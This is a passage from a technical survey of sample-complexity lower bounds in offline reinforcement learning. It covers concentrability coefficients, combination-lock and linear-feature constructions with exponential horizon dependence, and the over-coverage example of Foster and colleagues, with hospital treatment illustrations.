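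The construction for $C^\star$ between 1 and 2 uses all of this allowance. One state has a single action and receives a share $2-C^\star$ of the visits. The other $S$ states are the hard ones. They split the remaining $C^\star-1$ equally, and both actions are equally common in each. Each hard state appears in only about $(C^\star-1)N/S$ records, so the adversary can hide a gap of order $\sqrt{S/((C^\star-1)N)}$ between its two actions. The gap causes a loss only on a fraction $C^\star-1$ of visits, so the overall loss is of order $\sqrt{S(C^\star-1)/N}$.

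With several states, copying the majority no longer works, even for $C^\star<2$. Rashidinejad and colleagues give a two-state example. With $C^\star=1.2$, a state that accounts for nearly 20% of visits can have slightly more records of the wrong action than of the right one. A learner that picks the most common action there has regret of nearly 0.2, even with unlimited data.

**The term $S/N$** comes from states that never appear in the data, so it remains even when $C^\star=1$ and every record shows the best action. Suppose 100 rare conditions each affect one patient in 10,001, and the hospital has 10,000 records. Each condition has a 37% chance of being absent from the records, so on average about 0.37% of future patients have a condition with no record. For these patients the learner must choose a treatment without data, as with the untried arm. If one of two treatments works and the other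 does not, guessing lowers the overall success rate by about 0.0018. A bandit has only one state, which always appears, so it has no such term.

**Long horizons.** For Markov decision processes, Rashidinejad and colleagues use many copies of a four-state process. In each copy the learner makes one real decision, which leads to either a good state or a bad one. The good state gives a reward of 1 per step for about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, so a choice that lowers the probability of reaching it by $\delta$ loses about $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ in total reward. The process spends only about a $1-\gamma$ fraction of its time at the decision, so only about that fraction of the records are useful. For $C^\star\ge2$, the largest gap $\delta$ that can't be reliably detected from the data is therefore of order $\sqrt{SC^\star/((1-\gamma)N)}$. Multiplying it by $1/(1-\gamma)$ gives the cube of $1-\gamma$ in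 the table.

The $S/N$ term grows with the horizon for a similar reason. At each step, the agent has a chance of order $S/N$ of reaching a state that is missing from the data. In the construction, one wrong action there leads to a state where the reward is zero forever. This can happen at any of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, and each mistake loses up to $1/(1-\gamma)$ in reward.

Later work closed the gap between these bounds and what algorithms achieve. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors. For $C^\star>2$, Chen and colleagues put the number of records needed for a regret of $\varepsilon$ at the order of

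$$\frac{S\,C^\star}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}.$$

With 1,000 states, $C^\star=10$, a horizon of 100 steps and $\varepsilon=0.1$ (a thousandth of the largest possible return), this is $10^{12}$ records, up to a constant factor. The dependence on coverage remains when the objective includes risk as well as average return. For this case, *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) derives a lower bound that scales as $\sqrt{C^\star SH/K}$, where $K$ is the number of recorded episodes and $H$ is their length.

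### A logging policy chosen in advance

All these bounds take $C^\star$ as given. A hospital can choose its logging policy, the policy that its doctors follow while they record the data, but even a sensible choice can fail to keep $C^\star$ small. Chen and Jiang's trees already show this, but the ten-day tree has 59,049 final states. *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lee and colleagues, 2021) obtains the same number with only 11 states.

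Their construction is a combination lock. With three treatments and ten days, the lock has ten states in a row and one failure state. In each of the ten states, one treatment moves the patient forward and the other two lead to the failure state, which gives no reward and has no exit. The correct treatment in the tenth state gives a random reward with standard deviation 1. The mean reward is $2\varepsilon$ in one problem and $-2\varepsilon$ in the other.

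The hospital must fix its logging policy before it knows anything about the lock. In each state, the adversary then makes the correct treatment the one that the policy chooses least often, with probability at most 1/3. An episode therefore reaches the reward with probability at most $1/3^{10}$, or 1 in 59,049, and all other episodes look the same in both problems. A learned policy that completes the sequence with probability $q$ has regret $2\varepsilon(1-q)$ in one problem and $2\varepsilon q$ in the other, just as with the untried arm.

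The divergence between the two datasets is at most $8m\varepsilon^2/3^{10}$ for $m$ episodes. It follows that with fewer than about 1.2 million episodes, no learner can keep the regret below $\varepsilon=0.1$ with 95% probability in both problems. This is only a lower bound. To settle the sign of the reward with 95% confidence, a learner has to see it about 70 times, which takes about 4 million episodes even if the logging policy chooses the three treatments with equal probability. In general the number of episodes needed is at least of order

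$$\frac{A^{\min(S-1,\,H)}}{\varepsilon^2}$$

for $A$ actions, $S$ states and $H$ steps.

A learner that could choose its own treatments would need about a hundred episodes. It would try treatments in the first state until one moved the patient forward, repeat that one in later episodes, and go on to the second state. Finding the whole combination takes at most 30 episodes, and determining the sign of the reward with 95% confidence takes about 70 more. The fixed policy does not change in response to earlier results, and nearly all its episodes end early. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same contrast in terms of coverage, which an online learner can create through its choice of actions but an offline learner can get only from the data it is given.

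Choosing the three treatments with equal probability is the best fixed policy in the worst case. If doctors use surgery for 5% of patients in every state, as in the hospital example, the correct treatment can be surgery every time. Then only one episode in $20^{10}$, or about ten trillion, reaches the reward on average.

Starting from a good policy does not help either. In the lock, the best policy earns at most $2\varepsilon$, so the logging policy is already within $2\varepsilon$ of the best even though it earns almost nothing. Xiao and colleagues show that getting within $\varepsilon$ of the best still takes exponentially many episodes.

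The exponent is the smaller of $S-1$ and $H$, so the difficulty requires both many states and a long horizon. With $S$ states there are $A^S$ deterministic policies, and choosing actions uniformly is the same as mixing all of them equally. A uniform logging policy therefore visits every state-action pair at least $1/A^S$ times as often as any other policy. With three states and three treatments, no policy visits a pair more than 27 times as often as the logging policy, however long the episodes last. Xiao and colleagues use this to prove an upper bound with nearly the same exponent for the simplest method, which estimates the transition probabilities from the data and plans with them.

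How the data are collected matters as much as the amount. If the hospital could sample any state and treatment directly, as in a simulator, the number of samples required would be polynomial in $S$, $A$ and the horizon. If instead the goal is the long-run average reward, with no horizon, no finite number of episodes is enough. This is because the state that determines the average can be arbitrarily hard to reach within any recorded episode, while a policy that runs forever eventually reaches it.

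These are worst cases, and offline methods have often done well in experiments. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this is partly due to the choice of benchmarks. They found that nearly all the benchmarks behind the promising results used data from noisy versions of near-optimal policies, which makes $C^\star$ small. They consider this way of collecting data unrealistic.

### Finer measures of coverage

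$C^\star$ can overstate the difficulty. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* uses a "clipped" version, which caps the occupancy at $1/S$ before dividing by the data probability. This version is never larger than $C^\star$, and the upper and lower bounds on sample complexity still match up to logarithms.

A larger improvement takes the function class into account. The untried arm is a problem only because the class allows it to pay either 1 or 0. If the class tied its reward to that of arm 1, data on arm 1 would settle the matter. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *On The Statistical Complexity of Offline Decision-Making*, measure this with policy transfer coefficients. Let $f^\star$ be the true reward function in a one-step problem, and let $\pi$ be the policy that the learner wants to match. A pair $(\rho,C)$ is a policy transfer coefficient if every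 $f$ in the class $\mathcal F$ satisfies

$$\big(\mathbb E_{\pi}[f^\star-f]\big)^{2\rho}\;\le\;C\;\mathbb E_{\mu}\big[(f^\star-f)^2\big].$$

The right side contains the squared error on the data, and the left side the resulting error in $\pi$'s estimated return. If $C^\pi$ is finite, the inequality holds with $\rho=1$ and some $C\le C^\pi$, by the same argument that bounded regret in terms of reward error. In the untried-arm example, a wrong function has zero error on the data but misjudges arm 2 by 1, so no finite $C$ works for any $\rho$.

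The coefficients can be finite even when concentrability is infinite. Suppose a drug works only at or above an unknown dose, and the density of records just above that dose is proportional to the cube of the distance from it. A function that places the threshold too high by a small amount $t$ has a squared error of order $t^4$ on the data. Its error on a policy that picks doses uniformly is of order $t$. The condition therefore holds with $\rho=2$, although the ratio of the two densities is unbounded near the threshold.

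A learner can match a policy's return even when the data include none of the policy's actions. Suppose an action is a point in the plane, and the reward is 1 on one side of an unknown line through the origin and 0 on the other. Any policy that picks a uniformly random point on a circle around the origin has a return of exactly 1/2, wherever the line is. If the data come from one circle and the policy uses another, concentrability is infinite because the circles share no points, but the learner can still match the policy's return by picking uniformly from either circle.

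For $\rho\ge1$ and enough records $n$, Nguyen-Tang and Arora prove that the worst-case regret relative to $\pi$ is at least of order

$$\left(\frac{C\,d}{n}\right)^{1/(2\rho)},$$

where $d$ is the pseudo-dimension of the class, a measure of its size that for linear functions is roughly the number of coefficients. They also give an algorithm that matches this bound up to logarithms and a factor for the number of actions. With $Cd=1$ and 10,000 records, the rate is 0.01 for $\rho=1$ and 0.1 for $\rho=2$. Halving the regret takes four times as many records for $\rho=1$ and sixteen times as many for $\rho=2$.

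The same coefficients show how useful old records are to a learner that can also run new trials. With $n$ records and $m$ new trials, the worst-case regret is at least of order $\min\{(Cd/n)^{1/(2\rho)}, \sqrt{d/m}\}$. Combining the two sources cannot give a better worst-case rate than the better source alone. If $\rho=1$, $C=100$ and $d=1$, then 10,000 records are about as useful as 100 trials.

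For problems with $H$ steps, the lower bound becomes $(H^2Cd/n)^{1/(2\rho)}$. The upper bound is larger by a factor of $H$ and a factor that depends on the number of actions. Both results assume that the class is Bellman complete and contains every policy's Q-function, so the lower bound also shows that even these strong assumptions cannot make up for poor coverage.

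## Linear features: errors that grow exponentially with the horizon

A function class can let a learner estimate the value of an untried action from records of other actions, and the simplest classes that do this are linear. A feature map describes each state-action pair by a vector of $d$ numbers, $\phi(s,a)$, and the learner assumes that the value it is estimating is $\phi(s,a)^\top\theta$ for some unknown vector $\theta$. In a one-step problem, this assumption makes learning easy if the data are spread over all directions of the feature space. Over many steps, the number of records needed can grow exponentially with the horizon even when both conditions hold.

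### One step: untried actions are no obstacle

Suppose a hospital treats each patient once with a mix of two drugs, and the expected benefit is $\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2$. The doses $x_1$ and $x_2$ are scaled so that $x_1^2+x_2^2\le1$. Half of the $n$ patients on record received a full dose of the first drug alone, and the other half received a full dose of the second alone. Nobody received the mix (0.71, 0.71), so a policy that prescribes it has infinite concentrability.

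Least squares can still predict the benefit of the mix. It estimates each coefficient from $n/2$ records, with a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of individual outcomes. It then predicts the mix's benefit as 0.71 times the sum of the two estimates. The errors in the two estimates are independent and partly cancel, so this prediction is as accurate as the one for either drug alone.

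In general, let $\Sigma=\mathbb E_\mu[\phi\phi^\top]$ be the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ over the data. With many records, the prediction for an action with feature vector $x$ has a standard error of about

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{x^\top\Sigma^{-1}x}{n}}.$$

Feature coverage is the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$, which is the mean squared size of the data's features along the direction they cover worst. If no feature vector is longer than 1, the $d$ eigenvalues add up to at most 1, so feature coverage is at most $1/d$. When the data reach this limit, $\Sigma=I/d$ and the standard error is at most $\sigma\sqrt{d/n}$ for every action, including actions that don't appear in the data. With 20 features, $\sigma=1$ and 2,000 records, this bound is 0.1.

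Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, point out that evaluating a single policy requires even less coverage, because the data need to cover only the policy's average feature vector. A hospital that has always given the mix knows how well the mix works, even though it cannot separate the effects of the two drugs.

Feature coverage is a much weaker requirement on the data than concentrability. Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári (2024) explain in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL* that it requires good coverage of only the feature space, and there may be far more states than features. For example, a hospital chart with a trillion possible states may have only 20 features.

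### A special state on every level

Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, asked whether linearity and feature coverage are also enough over $H$ steps. They assumed the most favourable form of both conditions, with every policy's Q-function linear in the features and feature coverage exactly $1/d$ at every step. They proved that estimating the value of any given policy to constant accuracy, with 90% probability, can still take on the order of $(d/2)^H$ samples.

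Each level of the construction has $m=d/2$ ordinary states and one special state, with two actions in each state. The vector $e_i$ has a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, and $r_0$ is a small number that the adversary chooses.

| State on level $h$ | Action | Next state | Feature vector | Mean reward, $h<H$ | Mean reward, $h=H$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary state $c$ | 1 | Special state | $e_c$ | 0 | $r_0$ |
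| Ordinary state $c$ | 2 | Ordinary state $c$ | $e_{m+c}$ | 0 | $r_0$ |
| Special state | Either | Special state | $(e_1+\dots+e_m)/\sqrt m$ | $r_0(\sqrt m-1)\,m^{(H-h)/2}$ | $r_0\sqrt m$ |

An ordinary state on the last level gives a random reward of +1 or −1, with mean $r_0$. All other rewards are fixed. Every episode starts in the special state on level 1.

The data on each level are spread evenly over the ordinary states and both actions. The recorded feature vectors are therefore $e_1,\dots,e_d$ in equal shares, and $\Sigma=I/d$. The special state appears in the data only as the next state after action 1, so the data contain no rewards from it.

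To check that every Q-function is linear, start with the special state. Once there, an agent stays in special states until the end, whatever it does. Adding up the rewards from level $h$ onwards gives $r_0\,m^{(H-h+1)/2}$ for any policy. Before the last level, an ordinary state with action 1 gives no reward and leads to the next special state, so its value is $r_0\,m^{(H-h)/2}$, which is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt m$. A linear function with this number as each of its first $m$ coefficients predicts

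$$\frac1{\sqrt m}\cdot m\cdot r_0\,m^{(H-h)/2}=r_0\,m^{(H-h+1)/2}$$

for the special state, which is correct. The value of action 2 in an ordinary state does depend on the policy, but each such pair has a coefficient of its own, so any value fits. On the last level, setting all coefficients to $r_0$ works.

The value of the special state therefore grows by a factor of $\sqrt m$ with each level back from the end. With $d=20$ and $H=10$, each level has ten ordinary states and $m=10$. If $r_0=m^{-H/2}=10^{-5}$, the values are as follows.

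| Level | Value of an ordinary state with action 1 | Reward in the special state | Value of the special state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00001 | 0.000032 | 0.000032 |
| 9 | 0.000032 | 0.000068 | 0.0001 |
| 8 | 0.0001 | 0.00022 | 0.00032 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 1 |

### Ten billion samples

A second problem is identical except that $r_0=0$. All its mean rewards are zero, so every policy has value 0 instead of 1. Records from levels 1 to 9 have the same distribution in both problems, because the ordinary states there give no reward in either. Only records from the last level can distinguish the two problems, since a reward of +1 there has probability 0.5 in the second problem and 0.500005 in the first.

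The two-point method shows how little this difference helps. With a million records from the last level, the total variation distance between the two datasets is at most 0.005, so every estimator has an expected error of at least 0.497 in one of the problems. Always answering 0.5 uses no data and has an error of 0.5 in both, so a million records barely help. With $10^{10}$ records, the average reward has a standard error of $10^{-5}$, as large as the difference between the two problems' mean rewards. Choosing the problem whose mean reward is nearer to that average is still wrong 31% of the time. Getting it right 90% of the time takes about $6.6\times10^{10}$ records.

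The exponent is the horizon, so doubling the horizon from 10 levels to 20 squares the bound, from $10^{10}$ to $10^{20}$. Having few features helps only if the horizon is short. With four features the base is only 2, but 100 levels still give a bound of $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$.

This problem has only 110 states, so the difficulty does not come from a large state space. A single record of the special state on level 1 would distinguish the two problems, because its reward is 0.68 in one and 0 in the other. The evaluated policy visits only states that are missing from the data, so its concentrability is infinite. The theorem therefore shows that good feature coverage can't replace state coverage, although Foster and colleagues later proved a different bound that holds even when all-policy concentrability is finite.

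The two problems have the same transitions and differ only in their rewards, so a learner that knew the transitions exactly would face the same difficulty. The Q-functions are linear in the features, but the rewards are not. All recorded rewards on levels 1 to 9 are zero, so a linear reward function would also have to be zero in the special state, which would rule out the hidden reward of 0.68. Perdomo, Bartlett and colleagues (2022) also note in *A Complete Characterization of Linear Estimators for Offline Policy Evaluation* that a linear Q-function does not imply linear rewards.

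Wang, Foster and Kakade give a second construction in which the rewards are known and the transitions differ. Rewards occur only on the last level, where one state gives +1 and another gives −1, and the adversary changes the probabilities of reaching them. The number of samples needed is again exponential in the horizon. The data come from running a policy, so the difficulty does not depend on an artificial data distribution, but the result is weaker in that only the evaluated policy's Q-function is linear. Some weakening is unavoidable, since a learner can always evaluate the policy that produced the data by averaging its recorded rewards.

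### From evaluation to regret

So far the learner has only had to estimate a policy's value, and in the main construction all policies are equally good. Wang, Foster and Kakade turn their result into a bound on regret by adding a choice at the start. One action gives a reward of 0.5 and ends the episode. The other leads to the hard problem, which is worth either 0 or 1. Each action can have its own feature, so the Q-functions remain linear.

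This repeats the untried-arm example, where the worst-case regret was at least 0.25. A million records lower that bound only to 0.248. A pessimistic learner again chooses the safe option, which is worth 0.5, so its regret is 0.5 if the hard problem is worth 1. In that case, $C^\star$ is infinite.

### How least squares multiplies an error

The natural method for such problems is least-squares policy evaluation, which works backwards from the last level. On each level it fits a linear function to the recorded reward plus the estimated value of the next state. In the example with $d=20$, suppose the learner overestimates the special state on level 3 by 0.01. On level 2, action 1 leads there from every ordinary state, so the learner overestimates all ten of those values by 0.01 as well. The linear function that fits them then overestimates the special state on level 2 by

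$$\frac1{\sqrt{10}}\times10\times0.01\approx0.032.$$

The ten errors here are identical, so they add up instead of partly cancelling as the separate errors did in the one-step problem. This happens at each level from 9 to 1, so the error grows by a factor of $10^{4.5}$, or about 32,000. With a million records per level, the standard error is $\sqrt{20/10^6}\approx0.0045$ in the first regression and about 141 in the final estimate, although the true value is either 0 or 1. The estimate is still unbiased. Wang, Foster and Kakade say that the method has exponential variance, and their theorem shows that no other estimator can avoid exponential dependence on the horizon.

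Bellman completeness would prevent this error growth. The true one-step backup of the mistaken function is 0.01 too high in the special state on level 2, not 0.032, because the transition carries the error over unchanged. But no linear function is 0.01 too high in all eleven states, and the regression has data from only ten of them. If the class were complete, the backup would be linear and the regression would recover it. A backup averages over next states, so it cannot increase the largest error. With completeness and good feature coverage, a polynomial number of samples is enough.

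The other way out is to have data close to what the evaluated policy would visit. For each level $h$, let $\Lambda_h$ be the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ over the data. Let $\bar\Lambda_h$ be the same average over the next states in the data from level $h-1$, with the evaluated policy choosing the action (on level 1, it uses the starting state). The shift factor $C_h\ge1$ is a number for which $\bar\Lambda_h\preceq C_h\Lambda_h$. In words, the features that the method has to evaluate on level $h$ have at most $C_h$ times the mean square of the recorded features, in every direction. With $N$ samples per level and probability $1-\delta$, Wang, Foster and Kakade prove that the squared error of a suitably regularized version of the method is at most of order

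$$\Big(\prod_{h=1}^{H}C_h\Big)\,dH^5\sqrt{\frac{d\ln(dH/\delta)}{N}}.$$

We can calculate the product of the shift factors for their construction and the policy that always takes action 2. On levels 2 to 10, half of the next states are special, so the policy's features have mean square 1/2 along the special state's feature vector, compared with 1/20 in the data, and $C_h=10$. On level 1 the policy is certain to be in the special state, so $C_1=20$. The product is $20\times10^9=2\times10^{10}$. The variance of the unregularized estimate, calculated directly, is $2\times10^{10}/N$, so the product equals the amplification that makes the problem hard.

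The factors multiply, so each must be very close to 1 to keep the product small over a long horizon. A factor of 1.1 per level gives a product of 2.6 over ten levels but almost 14,000 over a hundred. If the data come from the evaluated policy, we can take $C_h=1$ at every level, so the product is 1. In general, even the best possible feature coverage guarantees only $C_h\le d$, which allows a product as large as $d^H$.

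### Amplification in experiments

Practical problems may be milder than this worst case. Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2021), in *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation*, tested this on six standard control tasks. They trained a policy for each task with ordinary online methods and kept the last hidden layer of the value network as the feature map. They then tried to evaluate that policy from a million records of its own behavior mixed with records from other policies.

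More data made the estimates worse. The table gives the root mean squared error of least-squares temporal difference learning (LSTD), which solves for all the values at once instead of working backwards. The tasks use two simulated walking robots, Hopper and Walker2d, and the true values average about 321 and 337, respectively.

| Records added from random behaviour | Error, Hopper | Error, Walker2d |
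|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 13.9 |
| 0.5 million | 9.4 | 32.7 |
| 1 million | 13.2 | 45.6 |
| 2 million | 16.9 | 67.8 |

Fitted Q-iteration was less stable. In CartPole, where values average about 90, adding a million records from one slightly worse policy pushed its error above 1,000. The tuning favoured the method in these results, because the researchers chose the regularization that gave the smallest true error, which nobody can measure with offline data alone.

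The features may not have represented the values exactly, so some of the error could have come from a poor fit. Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues also ran a simulation that rules out this explanation, with 100 random features, noiseless rewards and an exactly linear Q-function. The features covered every direction, but the error of fitted Q-iteration still grew exponentially with the number of rounds, though more slowly with 200 records than with 100.

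Two common methods fail in these experiments, but the data may still have been usable. At least 30% of the records came from the evaluated policy, and the researchers say that importance sampling, which reweights the records to match that policy, would have worked if the weights had been known.

### Two states and unlimited data

Enough data will eventually determine the answer in the ten-level construction, but in discounted problems, which have no last level, the data may not, however much there is. *A Variant of the Wang-Foster-Kakade Lower Bound for the Discounted Setting* (Amortila, Jiang and Xie, 2020) shows this with two states and one feature. State A gives no reward and leads to state B, which gives a reward $r$ at every step forever. The feature is $\gamma$ in A and 1 in B. All the data come from A.

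The value of B is $V(B)=r/(1-\gamma)$ and the value of A is $\gamma V(B)$, so both are linear in the feature with coefficient $\theta=V(B)$. With $\gamma=0.9$, feature coverage is $0.9^2=0.81$, close to the maximum of 1. But no record contains $r$, so if $r$ can be anything from 0 to 1, the value of A can be anything from 0 to 9, however many records there are.

The features are no help because of what a record says about $\theta$. In a one-step problem, a record says that $\phi^\top\theta$ equals the reward on average. With discounting, it says that

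$$\big(\phi(s,a)-\gamma\,\phi(s',a')\big)^\top\theta=r(s,a)$$

on average, where $a'$ is the evaluated policy's action in the next state. The data therefore give information about $\theta$ only along the difference in brackets. In this example the difference is $\gamma-\gamma\times1=0$, and every $\theta$ satisfies the equation.

Changing the feature of A to another number $x$ shows that feature coverage, here $x^2$, has little to do with the difficulty. The values stay linear only if the reward in A is $(x-\gamma)V(B)$. The table uses $\gamma=0.9$ and $V(B)=1$.

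| Feature of A ($x$) | Feature coverage ($x^2$) | Reward in A | Error factor per round of fitted Q-iteration | Feature-dynamics coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 | 1 | Infinite |
| 0.89 | 0.79 | −0.01 | 1.01 | 79 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.4 | 1.8 | 0.016 |

Each round of fitted Q-iteration multiplies the error in $\theta$ by $\gamma/x$, so with $x=0.5$ the error grows about 360-fold in ten rounds. LSTD instead solves $0.5\,\theta=-0.4+0.9\,\theta$ directly and finds $\theta=1$. Perdomo and colleagues prove that LSTD works under strictly weaker conditions than fitted Q-iteration. They also prove that when the equations LSTD solves have no unique solution, as with $x=0.9$, no method in a broad class of linear estimators can succeed, even with infinite data.

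The last column gives a measure that Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues propose for LSTD, calculated here for a policy that starts in A. A larger number means worse coverage, and for large $n$ the error bound grows with the square root of this measure. At $x=0.89$ the reward in A is a hundredth of $V(B)$, so noise in the observed reward is multiplied by a hundred in the estimate. Feature coverage at $x=0.89$ is almost the same as at $x=0.9$, where learning is impossible.

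We can extend the example to any number of features by copying it, and to choosing a policy by adding a second action. Suppose the second action in A leads to a state C, which gives a reward $r'$ forever, and each action has its own feature. The learner then cannot tell whether $r=1$ and $r'=0$ or $r=0$ and $r'=1$. The correct action has value 9 and the wrong one has value 0, so every learner has an expected regret of at least 4.5 in one of the two cases.

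Theorists usually expect results to carry over between discounted problems and problems with a fixed number of steps. Amortila, Jiang and Xie ask whether the contrast between their example and the ten-level one reflects a real difference between the two settings.

### The best data chosen in advance

Both examples would be easy if the data included the missing states. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zanette, 2020) therefore lets a helper choose the data. The helper knows the learning algorithm and every problem in the family, but not which problem is the real one, and must choose all the data in advance. For every state-action pair the helper selects, the learner sees the exact mean reward and transition probabilities, as if it had infinitely many records of that pair.

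When feedback is exact and the number of steps is fixed, the learner needs only $d$ well-chosen pairs on each of $H$ levels to work backwards without error. The ten-level problem above would take 200 pairs. Zanette proves that discounted problems can require a number of pairs exponential in $d$, even with exact feedback. More samples reduce the error from extrapolating noisy estimates, but they can't recover information that the next state's value has cancelled out of the equations.

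In Zanette's construction for finding a good policy, the actions are vectors $a$ of length at most 1 with $d$ non-negative entries, together with a safe action that gives a reward of 1/2 and ends the episode. Each problem has a hidden unit vector $w$ with non-negative entries and comes in a "plus" and a "minus" version. Action $a$ leads with probability $\min\{a^\top w/\gamma,\,1\}$ to a second state, where the same vectors are available again, and otherwise ends the episode. It gives a reward of $\max\{a^\top w-\gamma,\,0\}$ in the plus version and no reward in the minus version.

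In the plus version, the best action is $w$. It earns a reward of $1-\gamma$ at every step and the episode always continues, so its total discounted reward is 1. The optimal Q-function is $a^\top w$. If $a^\top w\le\gamma$, there is no immediate reward, and the episode continues with probability $a^\top w/\gamma$, which contributes $\gamma\times a^\top w/\gamma=a^\top w$. If $a^\top w>\gamma$, the immediate reward is $a^\top w-\gamma$ and continuing adds $\gamma$. In the minus version, every such action has value zero, which is also linear. One more feature represents the safe action.

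The two versions differ only for actions with $a^\top w>\gamma$, which form a small cap around $w$. If the data include no action from the cap, they are identical in both versions. The learner then has to choose between a safe 1/2 and an option worth 1 or 0 depending on the version, so its expected regret is at least 1/4 in at least one version. In high dimensions a cap is a tiny fraction of the sphere, and the helper has to place an action in every possible cap. By Zanette's formula, with $d=20$ and $\gamma=0.99$, this takes more than 70 billion different actions.

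An online learner needs 21 actions. It first plays $\gamma e_1,\dots,\gamma e_{20}$. The probability of reaching the second state after $\gamma e_i$ is the $i$-th entry of $w$, so these twenty actions reveal the whole vector. The learner then plays $w$ and sees whether the reward is 0.01 or 0. The helper can put the same twenty actions into an offline dataset, and the offline learner will also work out $w$. But the offline learner can't then try $w$, and the helper could not include that action without knowing $w$ beforehand.

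If the helper picks state-action pairs directly, as with a simulator, instead of picking policies to run, the exponential bound holds even when the Q-function of every policy is linear. It also applies to data chosen by optimal experimental design, the standard statistical method for spreading measurements over all directions of a feature space. Such a design uses at most $d(d+1)/2$ different pairs, or 210 for 20 features, and repeating those measurements gives no new information once the learner knows their exact results. By contrast, a learner that can keep sampling from the simulator as it learns needs only a polynomial number of samples under the same assumptions.

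## Data that cover every reachable state and still mislead

In every earlier problem that requires exponentially many records, the concentrability coefficient is enormous or infinite, so poor coverage of the states could be the cause. Chen and Jiang conjectured that learning can fail even when this coefficient is small for every policy and the function class contains $Q^\star$. Foster and colleagues proved the conjecture in 2021 with problems in which the learner chooses only once, between two actions.

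Their main theorem holds for any number of states $S\ge9$ and any discount factor between 1/2 and 1. It supplies a family of problems, a class of two candidate Q-functions and one data distribution, with these properties:

- All-policy concentrability is at most 16 in every problem.
- The class contains the Q-function of every policy, which is a much stronger assumption than realizability.
- Every algorithm that uses fewer than $c\,S^{1/3}$ records has expected regret of at least $c'/(1-\gamma)$ in some problem of the family, where $c$ and $c'$ are fixed positive numbers.

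No return can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, so this regret is a fixed fraction of the maximum. The number of states can grow without limit while the horizon, the coefficient and the class size stay fixed, so no sample-efficient method exists.

### One decision and a hidden subset

All but five states are intermediate, and the adversary secretly marks some of them as planted. In the initial state, action 1 leads to an end state W, and action 2 leads to a planted state picked uniformly at random. After that, the actions make no difference. A planted state leads to end state X with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise to Y. An unplanted state leads to Z with probability $\beta$ and otherwise to Y. The process stays in its end state forever, and the reward at each step is $3\gamma/8$ in W, 1 in X, 0 in Y and $\alpha/\beta$ in Z. No policy can reach an unplanted state, so none can reach Z.

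There are two types of problem, and each type includes one problem for every possible planted subset of the right size.

| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted share of the intermediate states ($\theta$) | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance that a planted state leads to X ($\alpha$) | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that an unplanted state leads to Z ($\beta$) | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward in Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Value of action 1, with $\gamma=0.9$ | 3.04 | 3.04 |
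| Value of action 2, with $\gamma=0.9$ | 2.03 | 4.05 |

Action 1 is therefore best in type 1 and action 2 in type 2, and the wrong choice costs about 1.01.

The reward in Z makes planted and unplanted states equally valuable. From an unplanted state, the agent reaches Z with probability $\beta$ and collects $\alpha/\beta$ per step there, so its average reward per step is $\alpha$, the same as from a planted state. The Q-function depends on the type but not on the planted subset, so two functions, $f_1$ and $f_2$, cover the whole family, however many subsets there are.

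Half of the records start from intermediate states, chosen uniformly from all of them, planted and unplanted. An eighth start from the initial state, and the rest are spread evenly over W, X and Y. Both actions are equally common in each state. No record starts from Z, so Z's reward never appears, and all other rewards are the same in both types.

The coefficient of 16 is the largest ratio between the probability that a policy visits a state and action and that pair's share of the data. Each action in the initial state, W, X and Y makes up 1/16 of the data, and a policy can visit it with probability at most 1, so the largest ratio is 16. In type 2, a policy can visit a given planted state and action with probability $4/S_1$, where $S_1$ is the number of intermediate states, and that pair makes up $1/(4S_1)$ of the data, so the largest ratio is again 16.

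Because the rewards are uninformative, the learner has to rely on where the intermediate states lead. The table gives the share of those states' records that end in each state.

| Next state | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X | ½ × ¼ = 1/8 | ¼ × ½ = 1/8 |
| Y | ½ × ¾ + ½ × ¼ = 1/2 | ¼ × ½ + ¾ × ½ = 1/2 |
| Z | ½ × ¾ = 3/8 | ¾ × ½ = 3/8 |

Counting next states therefore gives the learner no information about which action is best.

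### Over-coverage

The problem is hard because the data include records of states that no policy reaches, and the learner does not know which records to discard. Foster and colleagues call this over-coverage. If all the intermediate records came from planted states, X would follow a quarter of the time in type 1 and half the time in type 2, and 26 records would be enough to identify the type about nine times in ten. A hospital could face a similar problem if it learned from a national registry that included many patients of a kind it never treats, and its value estimates did not distinguish them from its own patients.

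The data do contain clues about which states are planted. One record in 16 shows action 2 in the initial state, and its next state must be planted. If an intermediate record starts from that planted state, its next state is informative. But with $n$ records, the expected number of such matches is only $n^2/(32S_1)$. For the hospital chart with 40 entries and a trillion states, a million records would give 0.03 matches on average, and about 30 million would give the required 26.

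The proof has to treat the planted subset as random. If each type had only one possible subset, a learner that knew the family would know which records to use. Foster and colleagues therefore average the distribution of the dataset over all subsets within each type and apply the two-point method to the two averages. They show that the total variation distance between these averages is at most 1/2 if

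$$n\le\frac{(S-5)^{1/3}}{20},$$

and then every learner has an expected regret of at least $\gamma^2/(32(1-\gamma))$ in some problem. With $\gamma=0.9$ this is about 0.25.

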